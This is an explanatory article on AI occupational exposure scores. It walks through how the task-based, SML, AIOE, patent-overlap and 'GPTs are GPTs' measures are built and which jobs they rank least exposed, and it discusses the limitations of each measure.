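# Task-exposure studies and the work least susceptible to AI

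## What does an AI exposure score measure?

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or substantially speed up. Researchers have published such scores for hundreds of US occupations, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund all use similar frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect. Exposure differs from automation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) write in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that a score does not measure displacement or adoption, or forecast wages.

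Researchers can rank occupations by their AI exposure scores, and those with the lowest scores appear least susceptible to AI. How strongly a low score supports that conclusion depends on how researchers produced it.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The scores are based on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and that a machine may take over only some of them. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) developed this idea in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain why demand for educated workers had risen as computers spread. They took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of a job, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform.

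"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" classifies tasks by whether anyone can write down the rules for doing them. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, as with monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It is non-routine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to put it into code. The paper also separates manual work from work with information or people, which gives four categories of tasks, and predicts how computerization will affect each.

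| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation: computers largely replace labor | Medical diagnosis, persuading, managing others: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers largely replace labor | Janitorial work, truck driving: computers do little of either |

Changes in US jobs broadly fitted the scheme. Between 1960 and 1998, the non-routine interactive content of the average job rose from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution, while routine cognitive content fell to the 44th.

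Truck driving is in the non-routine column because a driver can steer through city traffic without being able to state the rules for doing so, which leaves a programmer with no rules to code. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Autor and colleagues gave city driving as an example, along with reading scrawled handwriting on a check.

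Machine learning weakens the argument, because a system that learns from examples infers how inputs relate to outputs without anyone stating the rule. *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) concludes that the technology gets round Polanyi's paradox and will affect very different tasks from those affected by earlier automation. Exposure studies therefore still treat a job as a bundle of tasks, but they need a new test for which tasks a machine can do.

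### What the studies score

Researchers use O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, to identify what each occupation involves. O*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data for 923 of them. It contains more than 19,000 task statements and over 2,000 detailed work activities, which describe work more broadly. It also rates occupations on 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity and originality.

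Several occupations can share a detailed work activity, but each task belongs to only one occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with "Execute sales or other financial transactions", an activity of both gambling cage workers and online merchants. A rater who scores only the shared activity has to give both occupations the same score for it, even though cage workers cash checks for patrons in person and online merchants e-mail confirmations from a computer.

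O*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if it scores at least 67 percent on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance, and as "supplemental" otherwise. O*NET updates only part of the database each quarter, so some descriptions are older than others. Release 30.0 updated the task ratings of 78 occupations, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

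A study can score three different things with this material. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had people rate work activities against a rubric, and *GPTs are GPTs* applies a rubric to both activities and tasks. The computer scientist Edward Felten, with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, scored abilities by linking them to applications of AI. The economist Michael Webb measured how much the wording of task descriptions overlaps with that of AI patents.

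### From tasks to an occupation

Whatever data a study uses, the last step is usually a weighted average. For example, a hypothetical florist's assistant has four tasks, each with an exposure score from 0 to 1 and an importance weight.

| Task (invented example) | Exposure score | Importance weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers by hand | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Deliver orders | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 |
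| Serve customers at the counter | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Write descriptions for the shop's website | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.8 |

The occupation's score is the sum of the weighted scores divided by the sum of the weights, here 1.8 / 10 = 0.18. This is a low exposure score, even though the website task has the highest possible score and accounts for more than half of the 1.8. Another job whose four tasks each scored 0.18 would have the same overall score, though none of its tasks would be highly exposed.

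An exposure score also depends on how tasks are weighted. If all four tasks counted equally, the florist's assistant would score 0.325, nearly twice as much, even though AI's abilities hadn't changed. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in much of their analysis. They concede that ignoring finer differences in importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time.

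Averaging also narrows the differences between occupations' scores. On the five-point scale of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the standard deviation is 0.31 across tasks but 0.11 across occupations, and the middle half of occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50. A small change in the ratings can therefore move an occupation far up or down the ranking. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, cautions that occupational averages also hide differences among workplaces and among workers.

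### What a score leaves out

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. They don't distinguish between displacing labor and augmenting it, so a high score doesn't show whether AI will replace a worker or help one. If the florist's assistant can write the website text in half the time, the shop may cut the assistant's hours or ask for twice as much text.

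Exposure scores also leave out cost, law and custom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their rubric covers technical feasibility, not the economic, organizational, legal and cultural factors that influence adoption. A task can therefore be fully exposed while no employer uses AI for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that data on actual AI use can have the opposite problem and understate exposure, because low use of one company's system does not show that AI cannot help with a task through another product.

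The exposure measures in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* do not cover all robotics or mechanization, so a manual job could rank low on them and still be susceptible to automation by a kind of machine they leave out.

A list of separate tasks also doesn't capture how the tasks depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps in one run, a person has to check only the finished report, and in the paper's model this check takes the same effort whether AI did one step or three. An employer may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better if it stood alone, because AI is already doing the steps next to it. If the exposed steps are scattered among human ones, each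 needs its own check and the gain from using AI shrinks.

Demirer and colleagues found that, among workflows with equal shares of exposed steps, AI carried out fewer steps when the exposed steps were more spread out. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model generate it. They also ran the test on business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Two occupations with the same exposure score may therefore have quite different prospects.

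Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, raise a deeper doubt about the list of tasks itself. It includes only what someone can itemize, so it misses much tacit knowledge, trust and judgment. If AI is also worst at what the list misses, interpersonal and judgment-heavy jobs are less exposed than their scores suggest. *GPTs are GPTs* concedes that its analysis would largely fail if tasks turned out to be a poor description of how people work.

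### Ranks and levels

An occupation's exposure level is how much of its work is exposed to AI, while its rank shows only how it compares with other occupations. Some occupation always ranks last, even if AI could do most of its work, so a low rank doesn't show that AI can't do the job.

Exposure scores depend heavily on researchers' choices. In the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, the average occupation scores 0.14 if only tasks exposed to a language model on its own count, 0.30 if tasks that would need additional software get half credit, and 0.46 if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit those tasks deserve. Scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues report an experiment in which Yin and colleagues had three newer AI models apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*, and the models' average scores differed by a factor of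 3.6.

Exposure rankings are more stable than exposure levels in some respects. When Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi gave their rating models news, research and details of the workplace, the added information mainly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. But different indices often disagree. Frank and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lund and colleagues, compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly, and in some cases negatively, correlated. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the indices concern different technologies.

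### The three engineering bottlenecks

The expectation that manual, creative and social work would resist automation longest owes much to *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by Frey and Osborne that was published as a journal article in 2017. They started from the task model and argued that the boundary it drew around what computers could do had moved. City driving and reading handwriting, the examples from 2003, had within ten years become problems that engineers could specify. They thought it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks."

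Perception and manipulation was a bottleneck because robots had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered view, handling irregular ones and recovering after they dropped something. This made a private home much harder for them to work in than a warehouse. Creative intelligence was a bottleneck because it was hard to define what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to encode it, even though programs could already compose music and make drawings. Social intelligence, which people use in negotiation, persuasion and care, required recognizing emotion in real time and common sense that people find hard to articulate. Frey and Osborne expected occupations that rely on these capacities to be safe from automation for the next decade or two.

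"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) makes a narrower claim than the one often attributed to it. It does not treat manual work in general as safe, and it places most transport and production workers in its high-risk group. It also notes that changing the surroundings can remove some bottlenecks to automation. The robot maker Kiva Systems, for example, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its machines could find their way. The paper does not list judgment as a bottleneck. It considers occupations that require subtle judgment increasingly susceptible, on the grounds that an algorithm can decide without human bias.

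Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand, using 1 if they thought all of the tasks automatable and 0 if not. They then picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the labels and these variables, and used it to assign each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization. The study became famous for its finding that occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

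In tests on labels held back from training, the classifier scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the researchers labeled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were correct, since they used no data on actual automation. All nine variables represented bottlenecks to automation, so the model could separate safe occupations from risky ones only on that basis. The low probabilities for dexterous, creative and caring jobs therefore largely reflect the starting assumption that such work is hard to automate.

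Critics at the time objected mainly to giving each occupation a single label, because this ignores the mix of tasks within it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn repeated the analysis at the level of tasks, the high-risk share fell to between 9 and 14 percent across OECD countries. Researchers have since largely agreed that occupation-wide labels are too coarse.

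## Which jobs scored lowest before large language models?

Later studies scored smaller units of work instead of giving each occupation a single label. Three came out between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT brought large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language) into wide use in late 2022. All three rank hundreds of US occupations. One uses crowd workers' ratings of work activities, another uses links between AI applications and human abilities, and the third uses the wording of patents.

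### Suitability for machine learning

The suitability-for-machine-learning (SML) score began as a checklist. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, set out eight criteria for telling which tasks suit the technology. They had in mind mainly supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples paired with correct answers, such as medical records paired with diagnoses. A task fits better if:

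1. it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as in predicting from a loan application whether the borrower will default;
2. large digital data sets of such pairs exist, or someone can create them;
3. it has clear goals and gives clear feedback;
4. it needs no long chain of reasoning based on common sense or varied background knowledge;
5. nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision;
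6. some errors are tolerable;
7. the pattern to be learned doesn't change quickly;
8. it needs no specialized dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The last criterion rules out much manual work. Robots were still "quite clumsy" at handling objects in unstructured surroundings, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed more on robot hardware than on machine learning.

Other criteria make parts of professional jobs less suited to AI. According to the article, a system could learn to pick out documents relevant to a lawsuit but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or developing a winning strategy. It could also read medical scans but would be much less suited to comforting patients or dealing with other doctors.

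Machines could already do some judgment-heavy work. They did well at Go and chess, which require long planning, because a computer can simulate the games perfectly and produce millions of examples with known outcomes. Design software had also produced a heat exchanger that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design. In most real situations, though, a machine had no such simulator and no clear test of success.

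None of the eight criteria is about dealing with people. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were surprised to find that some sales and customer work was potentially a very good fit. A company with transcripts of many online sales chats, for example, could train a chatbot to recognize which answers tend to lead to a sale.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned the checklist into a score in 2018. They wrote a rubric of 23 statements, and crowd workers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5 for each of 2,069 O*NET work activities. Ten workers rated each activity, according to Brynjolfsson's *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (2020). The researchers averaged the median ratings to score each activity, applied that score to the tasks that involve it, and averaged the task scores within each of 964 occupations.

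| Lowest | SML | Highest | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 2.78 | Concierges | 3.90 |
| Animal scientists | 3.09 | Mechanical drafters | 3.90 |
| Archeologists | 3.11 | Morticians and funeral directors | 3.89 |
| Announcers | 3.13 | Credit authorizers | 3.78 |
| Stucco masons and plasterers | 3.14 | Brokerage clerks | 3.78 |

Massage therapists score far lower than any other occupation, about six standard deviations below the average of 3.47. The next four occupations are within 0.05 of one another. Massage therapy is also the only occupation to score below 3, the neutral point of the scale. Even plastering is rated under the rubric as slightly more suitable for machine learning than unsuitable.

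Scores for individual tasks range more widely than scores for occupations, from 2.38 to 4.48, because most jobs mix tasks that are suitable for machine learning with tasks that are not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found few if any occupations in which every task was suitable, and concluded that machine learning would reorganize jobs more than it would eliminate them.

Contact with people doesn't guarantee a low score, since concierges and morticians are near the top. The article doesn't explain individual rankings. Much of a concierge's work, such as answering common questions and making reservations, fits the criteria well, but morticians' high ranking is harder to explain.

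Averaging also means no single obstacle can make a task score very low. If all 23 statements count equally, changing one answer from 5 to 1 lowers the score by 4/23, or about 0.17. A task that a machine cannot physically perform could therefore still score well if it has plentiful data, clear goals and a tolerance for error.

The low scores for manual work partly reflect an assumption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in a footnote that they "considered extensive physical activity a challenge" for machine learning, and give this as an example of their focus on near-term opportunities. A massage therapist's low score is therefore weak evidence about what a future robot could do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, a web page on a follow-up project, describes plans for separate rubrics for robotics and other technologies.

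### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, scored the abilities that workers need instead of the things they do. They began with ten applications in which AI had made measurable progress since 2010, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit:

- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
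- image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images
- reading comprehension, language modeling and translation
- speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music tracks

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then judged how closely each application relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. From their answers, Felten and colleagues calculated a relatedness score between 0 and 1 for every pair. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure to AI:

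Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

Here j stands for an ability, and x₁ⱼ is the relatedness of the first application to that ability. An ability that scored 0.5 with all ten applications would have an exposure of 5. The AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) of an occupation k is a weighted average of these ability scores:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Σⱼ is the sum over all 52 abilities. Lⱼₖ is the level of ability j that occupation k requires, which the paper calls its prevalence, and Iⱼₖ is the ability's importance to the occupation. Both come from O*NET, and the researchers divide each by the highest value on its scale so that the two count equally. For a chief executive, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5. Static strength has the minimum importance of 1 and a level of 0, so it does not affect the result.

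Suppose, with invented numbers, that oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and static strength an exposure of 2. A desk job with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for these abilities scores 5.2. A job that needs as much comprehension but also a lot of strength, with weights of 0.8 and 0.8, scores 4.0. AI is equally relevant to the comprehension in both jobs, but the need for strength pulls down the second job's average.

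This effect is large for surgeons. When Felten and colleagues added up exposure across abilities without dividing by the total weight, surgeons had the third-highest total of any occupation and physicists the fourth. Surgeons ranked so high partly because they need so many abilities of every kind. After the division, physicists were still 1.35 standard deviations above the average, but surgeons fell to just below it. The division gives the relative exposure that the researchers wanted to measure, but it also means that a job with a great deal of exposed mental work can get a middling score.

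Finally, they rescaled the scores of 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

| Rank | Least exposed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dancers | Genetic counselors |
| 2 | Fitness trainers and aerobics instructors | Financial examiners |
| 3 | Helpers of painters, paperhangers, plasterers and stucco masons | Actuaries |
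| 4 | Reinforcing iron and rebar workers | Purchasing agents, except wholesale, retail and farm products |
| 5 | Textile and garment pressers | Budget analysts |

Eleven of the 20 least exposed occupations are in construction, including roofers, bricklayers and fence erectors. The 20 also include athletes, landscapers and dining room attendants. The 20 most exposed are almost all white-collar jobs, including judges (6th), clinical, counseling and school psychologists (12th), and arbitrators, mediators and conciliators (20th).

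Felten and colleagues compare surgeons with slaughterers to show what determines a job's ranking. Both jobs require manual dexterity, finger dexterity and a steady hand, but surgeons also rely heavily on deductive and inductive reasoning, ordering information and noticing when something is wrong. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of exposure and slaughterers at the 2nd.

A second comparison shows how strongly physical demands lower a score. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the O*NET ability requirements for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. Sensory abilities, such as vision and hearing, make up 90.6 percent of the remaining fifth for accountants, but only 52.6 percent for the technicians. The rest is physical and psychomotor abilities, which therefore account for about 2 percent of all requirements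 for accountants and 9 percent for technicians.

The low rank of physical jobs is unsurprising, because none of the ten applications involves a robot. The researchers deliberately excluded robotics and autonomous vehicles to isolate AI. They also treat the pattern as "a measure of support" for their method, since it matches what scientists thought about AI. But that support is limited, because a list of applications made up of games, images, language and sound was always likely to seem more relevant to reasoning than to lifting.

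Exposure scores don't measure interpersonal skill separately, because O*NET sorts its 52 abilities into cognitive, psychomotor, physical and sensory families, with none for social abilities. A mediator's ability to understand and express speech counts as cognitive and so raises the score, but the ability to win the trust of two hostile parties has no entry of its own. Mediators and psychologists therefore score high because their work relies on language and reasoning, which AI applications also involve. Their scores don't measure whether clients would accept a machine in the role or whether it would do the job well.

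The same is largely true of judges. The formula includes how much reasoning a job requires, but not whether a case is new or whether anyone can measure the quality of a decision. Felten and colleagues also take no position on whether AI will replace workers or help them.

The links between applications and abilities stayed consistent when the researchers used only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering. Leaving out some applications changed little. The researchers also found a strong positive correlation between AIOE and the use of AI skills in job postings. This suggests that the index identifies occupations in which employers want AI skills, though job postings can't show what AI is unable to do in the lowest-scoring jobs.

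### Overlap with AI patents

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure using patents instead of asking people to rate tasks or abilities. He reasoned that patents describe what inventors are building a technology to do, so he counted a task as exposed if patents described something similar. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, his data consisted of 16,400 patents and 8,000 pairs of words.

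Webb used software that analyzes grammar to extract pairs, each made up of a verb and its object, from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores higher if its pairs are common among the patent titles. He then averaged the task scores for each occupation, giving more weight to its most important tasks.

In an invented example, the task "interpret tests to diagnose disease" contains two pairs, "interpret tests" and "diagnose disease." If these make up 0.1 and 0.3 percent of all pairs in AI patent titles, the task's exposure is the average, 0.2 percent. This figure is useful only for comparing tasks or occupations, and does not measure the share of work that AI can do.

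AI turned out to be aimed at high-skilled tasks, in contrast to software and robots. Among the occupations Webb found most exposed were clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists, whose work involves a lot of measurement and detection. Low exposure was typical of three kinds of work:

- reasoning about situations that have not come up before, as researchers do
- interpersonal work, such as teaching and managing
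- manual work outside factories

These results come from counting words in patent titles, which can make a task's score too low or too high. Patent titles typically name technical functions, such as classifying images or predicting failures. A task like consoling a bereaved family would score close to zero if no inventor used such words in a title, regardless of what AI could do. A task can also score too high because it shares a verb and an object with a much easier one.

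Patents are also an imperfect record of technology. Companies patent inventions that never work well enough to sell, and they keep some successful ones secret or publish them without a patent. Webb last revised the paper in January 2020, so its patents reflect what inventors were trying to do with AI before the large language models that followed.

An important advantage of the method is that it can be applied to older technologies whose effects are already visible. Webb used patents for software and industrial robots to calculate separate exposure scores for each technology, then compared the scores with changes in US employment and wages between 1980 and 2010. Employment and wages both fell in occupations with high exposure to either technology, so the overlap between patents and tasks gave some indication of which jobs would fare badly.

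The comparison doesn't prove that robots or software caused the declines. Employers did not adopt them at random, and other changes, such as foreign competition, may have hurt some of the same occupations. The method's success with robots and software also doesn't establish that its AI scores are right, since AI may affect the jobs it reaches differently.

Webb nevertheless used the historical relationship to forecast AI's effect on wages. He estimated that if AI replaces labor over the long run as the earlier technologies did, it will narrow the gap between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles, because better-paid workers do more of the exposed tasks. He expected no effect on the top 1 percent.

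Because the scores for each technology are separate, a manual job outside a factory can rank low for AI and high for robots.

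## Which jobs did "GPTs are GPTs" find least exposed, and why?

Unlike the three earlier measures, Eloundou and colleagues' score measures exposure to large language models specifically. They published it in March 2023 and a revised version in the journal *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, had ties to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The fourth, Daniel Rock, had worked on the SML score.

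### The rubric

Raters sorted tasks into three classes, depending on what could halve the working time at equal quality:

- **E0, no exposure:** neither the model nor software built on it would halve the time.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model would halve the time on its own, through an interface such as ChatGPT.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

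Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The software in E2 can be hypothetical, as long as it is easy to imagine. A fourth label, E3, covered tasks that need a system for viewing or creating images, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their results.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it fairly high because they expected real time savings to fall short of their estimates. In their trial labeling, the threshold closely matched whether a model could do the core of a task. Under this threshold, a task on which AI saves 40 percent of the time is rated E0, the same as one on which it saves none.

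The rubric also specified what AI could do. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. This model handled only text, could take in up to 2,000 words and couldn't draw on facts less than a year old unless the worker supplied them. Summarizing a report was therefore E1 if the report fit within 2,000 words and E2 if it was longer. The image system could read a scanned page but couldn't take in video or reliably measure things in a picture.

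### Alpha, beta and zeta

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels, then:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. Beta gives E2 tasks half credit because someone would have to invest in the extra software first, and it is the score that the researchers use unless they state otherwise. Take a hypothetical receptionist at a veterinary clinic, with ten tasks:

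| Label | Tasks (invented example) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Write reminder letters; translate care leaflets | 2 |
| E2 | Book appointments; answer questions from the clinic's records; summarize long insurance files | 3 |
| E0 | Hold animals on the scale; comfort owners in person; clean the waiting room; stock shelves; carry supplies | 5 |

If all ten tasks count equally, α = 2/10 = 0.20, β = (2 + 1.5)/10 = 0.35 and ζ = 5/10 = 0.50. With the same task labels, half of the job's tasks are exposed under ζ but only a fifth under α.

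This explains why the study's headline figures differ so much. The 2023 version used beta and reported that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. In the abstract of the *Science* version, Eloundou and colleagues instead give the two extremes. They estimate that 1.8 percent of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is also counted.

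| At least half of tasks exposed | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, 2023 version | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| Occupations, 2023 version | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| Occupations, *Science* version | 1.8% | 17.8% | 46.2% |

Most of the difference comes from how much weight each version gives to software that may not exist yet. One version also reports a share of workers and the other a share of occupations. Counting workers gives large occupations more weight, but this matters much less. In the *Science* version, 18.5 percent of workers and 17.8 percent of occupations are above the halfway mark on beta.

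Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, reproduce a page of the *Science* article as an example of economists equating exposure with job loss. The same page also reports an exploratory exercise that gives reason for caution. Using a different rubric, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) rated only 1.86 percent of tasks as ones that language models with added software could fully automate without human oversight. It rated more than 71 percent as having at least some part that such a system could plausibly do well. That is more than the 56 percent of tasks that GPT-4 labeled E1 or E2 in the 2023 version, which suggests that some E0 tasks contain parts that AI can do. Nobody checked the automation ratings against human ones.

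### The least exposed jobs

"GPTs are GPTs" lists 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 labeled any task as exposed. About a third are in construction, including stonemasons, cement masons, pile driver operators and the helpers of carpenters, roofers and painters. The list also includes motorcycle mechanics, tire repairers, power-line installers, oil and gas roustabouts, slaughterers, short-order cooks and dishwashers. Athlete is the only occupation on the list that isn't a trade, machine operation or manual service job.

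A single exposed task is enough to keep an occupation off the list of 34 with zero exposure. Massage therapists, who had the lowest SML score, and dancers, who had the lowest AIOE score, are not on the list. Athletes, dining room attendants and painters' helpers are on it, and all three were also among the 20 least exposed occupations in the AIOE index.

The averages show the same pattern across the whole economy. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much education, experience and training they require, and the human ratings rise steeply from the first to the fourth:

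| Preparation needed | Examples | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Dishwashers, floor sanders | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Some | Orderlies, tellers | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium | Electricians, barbers | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Considerable | Graphic designers, database administrators | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Extensive | Lawyers, pharmacists | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Jobs with low exposure can still be skilled. Occupations that workers enter through an apprenticeship have a mean beta of 0.04, lower than jobs that need little or no preparation. Their median income is about $56,000, compared with about $33,000 for jobs with short on-the-job training, which have a mean beta of 0.21. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that he was surprised to find higher-wage workers more exposed, because people had tended to think lower-wage work, such as clerical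 jobs, was more open to automation.

Manual trades score low however much weight hypothetical software gets. The alpha measure gives added software no credit, and zeta gives it full credit. Jobs needing considerable preparation rise from 0.23 on alpha to 0.71 on zeta, while apprenticeship trades rise only to 0.07. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores from "GPTs are GPTs" over broad occupational groups and found construction and extraction lowest, at 0.069, and computer and mathematical jobs highest, at 0.741.

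### What the rules decided in advance

Much of this pattern follows from the instructions given to raters. The rubric gives adjusting, cleaning or repairing products after an inspection as an example of an E0 task, because the model has no body and more than half the task requires hands. The added software in E2 could search documents or handle images, but it couldn't move anything. Under these rules, raters had to rate laying stone E0. That score is right for a text model on a laptop, but it doesn't measure exposure to robots.

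The labeling process reinforced the rule. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the work activities that clearly required a lot of physical effort or manual dexterity themselves, and left most of the others to contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 rated every task separately, but it used nearly the same rubric, which the researchers had adjusted to bring its answers closer to human labels. Its agreement with those labels is therefore not independent evidence that manual work is unexposed.

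Raters were instructed to choose E0 if a task required "a high degree of human interaction", such as an in-person demonstration. They didn't have to estimate whether a model would save any time. A low score for teaching or caring tasks may therefore reflect this instruction more than any judgment about what a language model can do.

The rubric classes other example tasks as exposed. It labels "Negotiate purchases or contracts" E2 because each side could write down its point of view and a model could help resolve the dispute, if people accepted the tool. Prescribing medication is also E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions, even though a person still has to make the final decision. Computer scientists' task of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology is E1 because a model can learn the theory in training.

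A doctor's task can count as exposed because AI speeds up everything except the decision, and the rubric doesn't measure how hard that decision is. Eloundou and colleagues report that human raters and GPT-4 both tended to get "stuck" on tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as counseling. Both had similar trouble with meetings and negotiations, because using AI for them would require several people to change their habits.

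### Science and critical thinking

The researchers examined judgment more directly with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how exposure varies with each skill while holding the others constant. They rescaled O*NET's ratings of each skill's importance in an occupation to a scale of 0 to 1, then regressed the human exposure scores on the ratings for ten basic skills and programming.

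Science and critical thinking skills were clearly negatively associated with exposure. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top is associated with a beta 0.23 lower for science and 0.20 lower for critical thinking, compared with 0.62 higher for programming and 0.47 higher for writing. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that occupations requiring science and critical thinking are less likely to be affected by current language models.

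The regression compares occupations with the same measured needs for other skills, so it can't show that jobs rich in critical thinking have low exposure overall. Few jobs require critical thinking without also requiring reading and writing, which raise the score. Human raters put mathematicians at 100 percent on zeta and animal scientists at 78 percent on beta. The association with critical thinking also weakens as the measure gives more weight to added software, from −0.26 on alpha to −0.13 on zeta, while the association with science grows stronger.

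Active listening raises beta by 0.21 over the full range of the scale, and speaking raises it by 0.13. Neither skill is the same as earning a client's trust, but the result doesn't support the idea that communication protects a job from exposure. Skill in choosing methods for teaching or learning is associated with lower exposure, at −0.21.

### How far the raters agreed

The labels are less reliable for some measures than for others. Eloundou and colleagues compared human ratings with GPT-4's task by task and found correlations of 0.22 for alpha, 0.59 for beta and 0.65 for zeta, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

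The agreement rate for alpha looks much better, at 80.8 percent, but this is misleading. Humans labeled about 15 percent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14 percent. Two raters who handed out E1 labels at random in those proportions would still agree on about 75 percent of tasks, mostly because both would usually choose something else:

0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75

On zeta, the same calculation gives about 50 percent, but the actual figure was 82.1 percent. Humans and GPT-4 largely agreed on whether a language model could help with a task at all, but not on whether it could do so without extra software. An occupation's low alpha is therefore weak evidence, especially in professional work. For jobs needing extensive preparation, the mean alpha was 0.23 from humans and 0.13 from GPT-4, while for jobs needing little or none, the means were nearly identical, at 0.03 and 0.04.

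Eloundou and colleagues treat neither the human ratings nor GPT-4's as the truth, though they use the human ones for their main results. The human annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labeled it. According to the *Science* article, they also had a limited understanding of workflows and specialist software. The researchers collected more labels where disagreement was large, but they say that properly validating the scores would take people who do the jobs or know them in depth. GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the examples in it.

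### Comparison with earlier measures

To see how much their beta scores added to earlier exposure measures, Eloundou and colleagues ran another regression on about 680 occupations, using the earlier measures to predict the scores. SML, Webb's software score and a measure of routine cognitive work were all positively associated with exposure to language models. Webb's AI score was also positively associated with exposure in the human ratings and in one of two sets of GPT-4 ratings.

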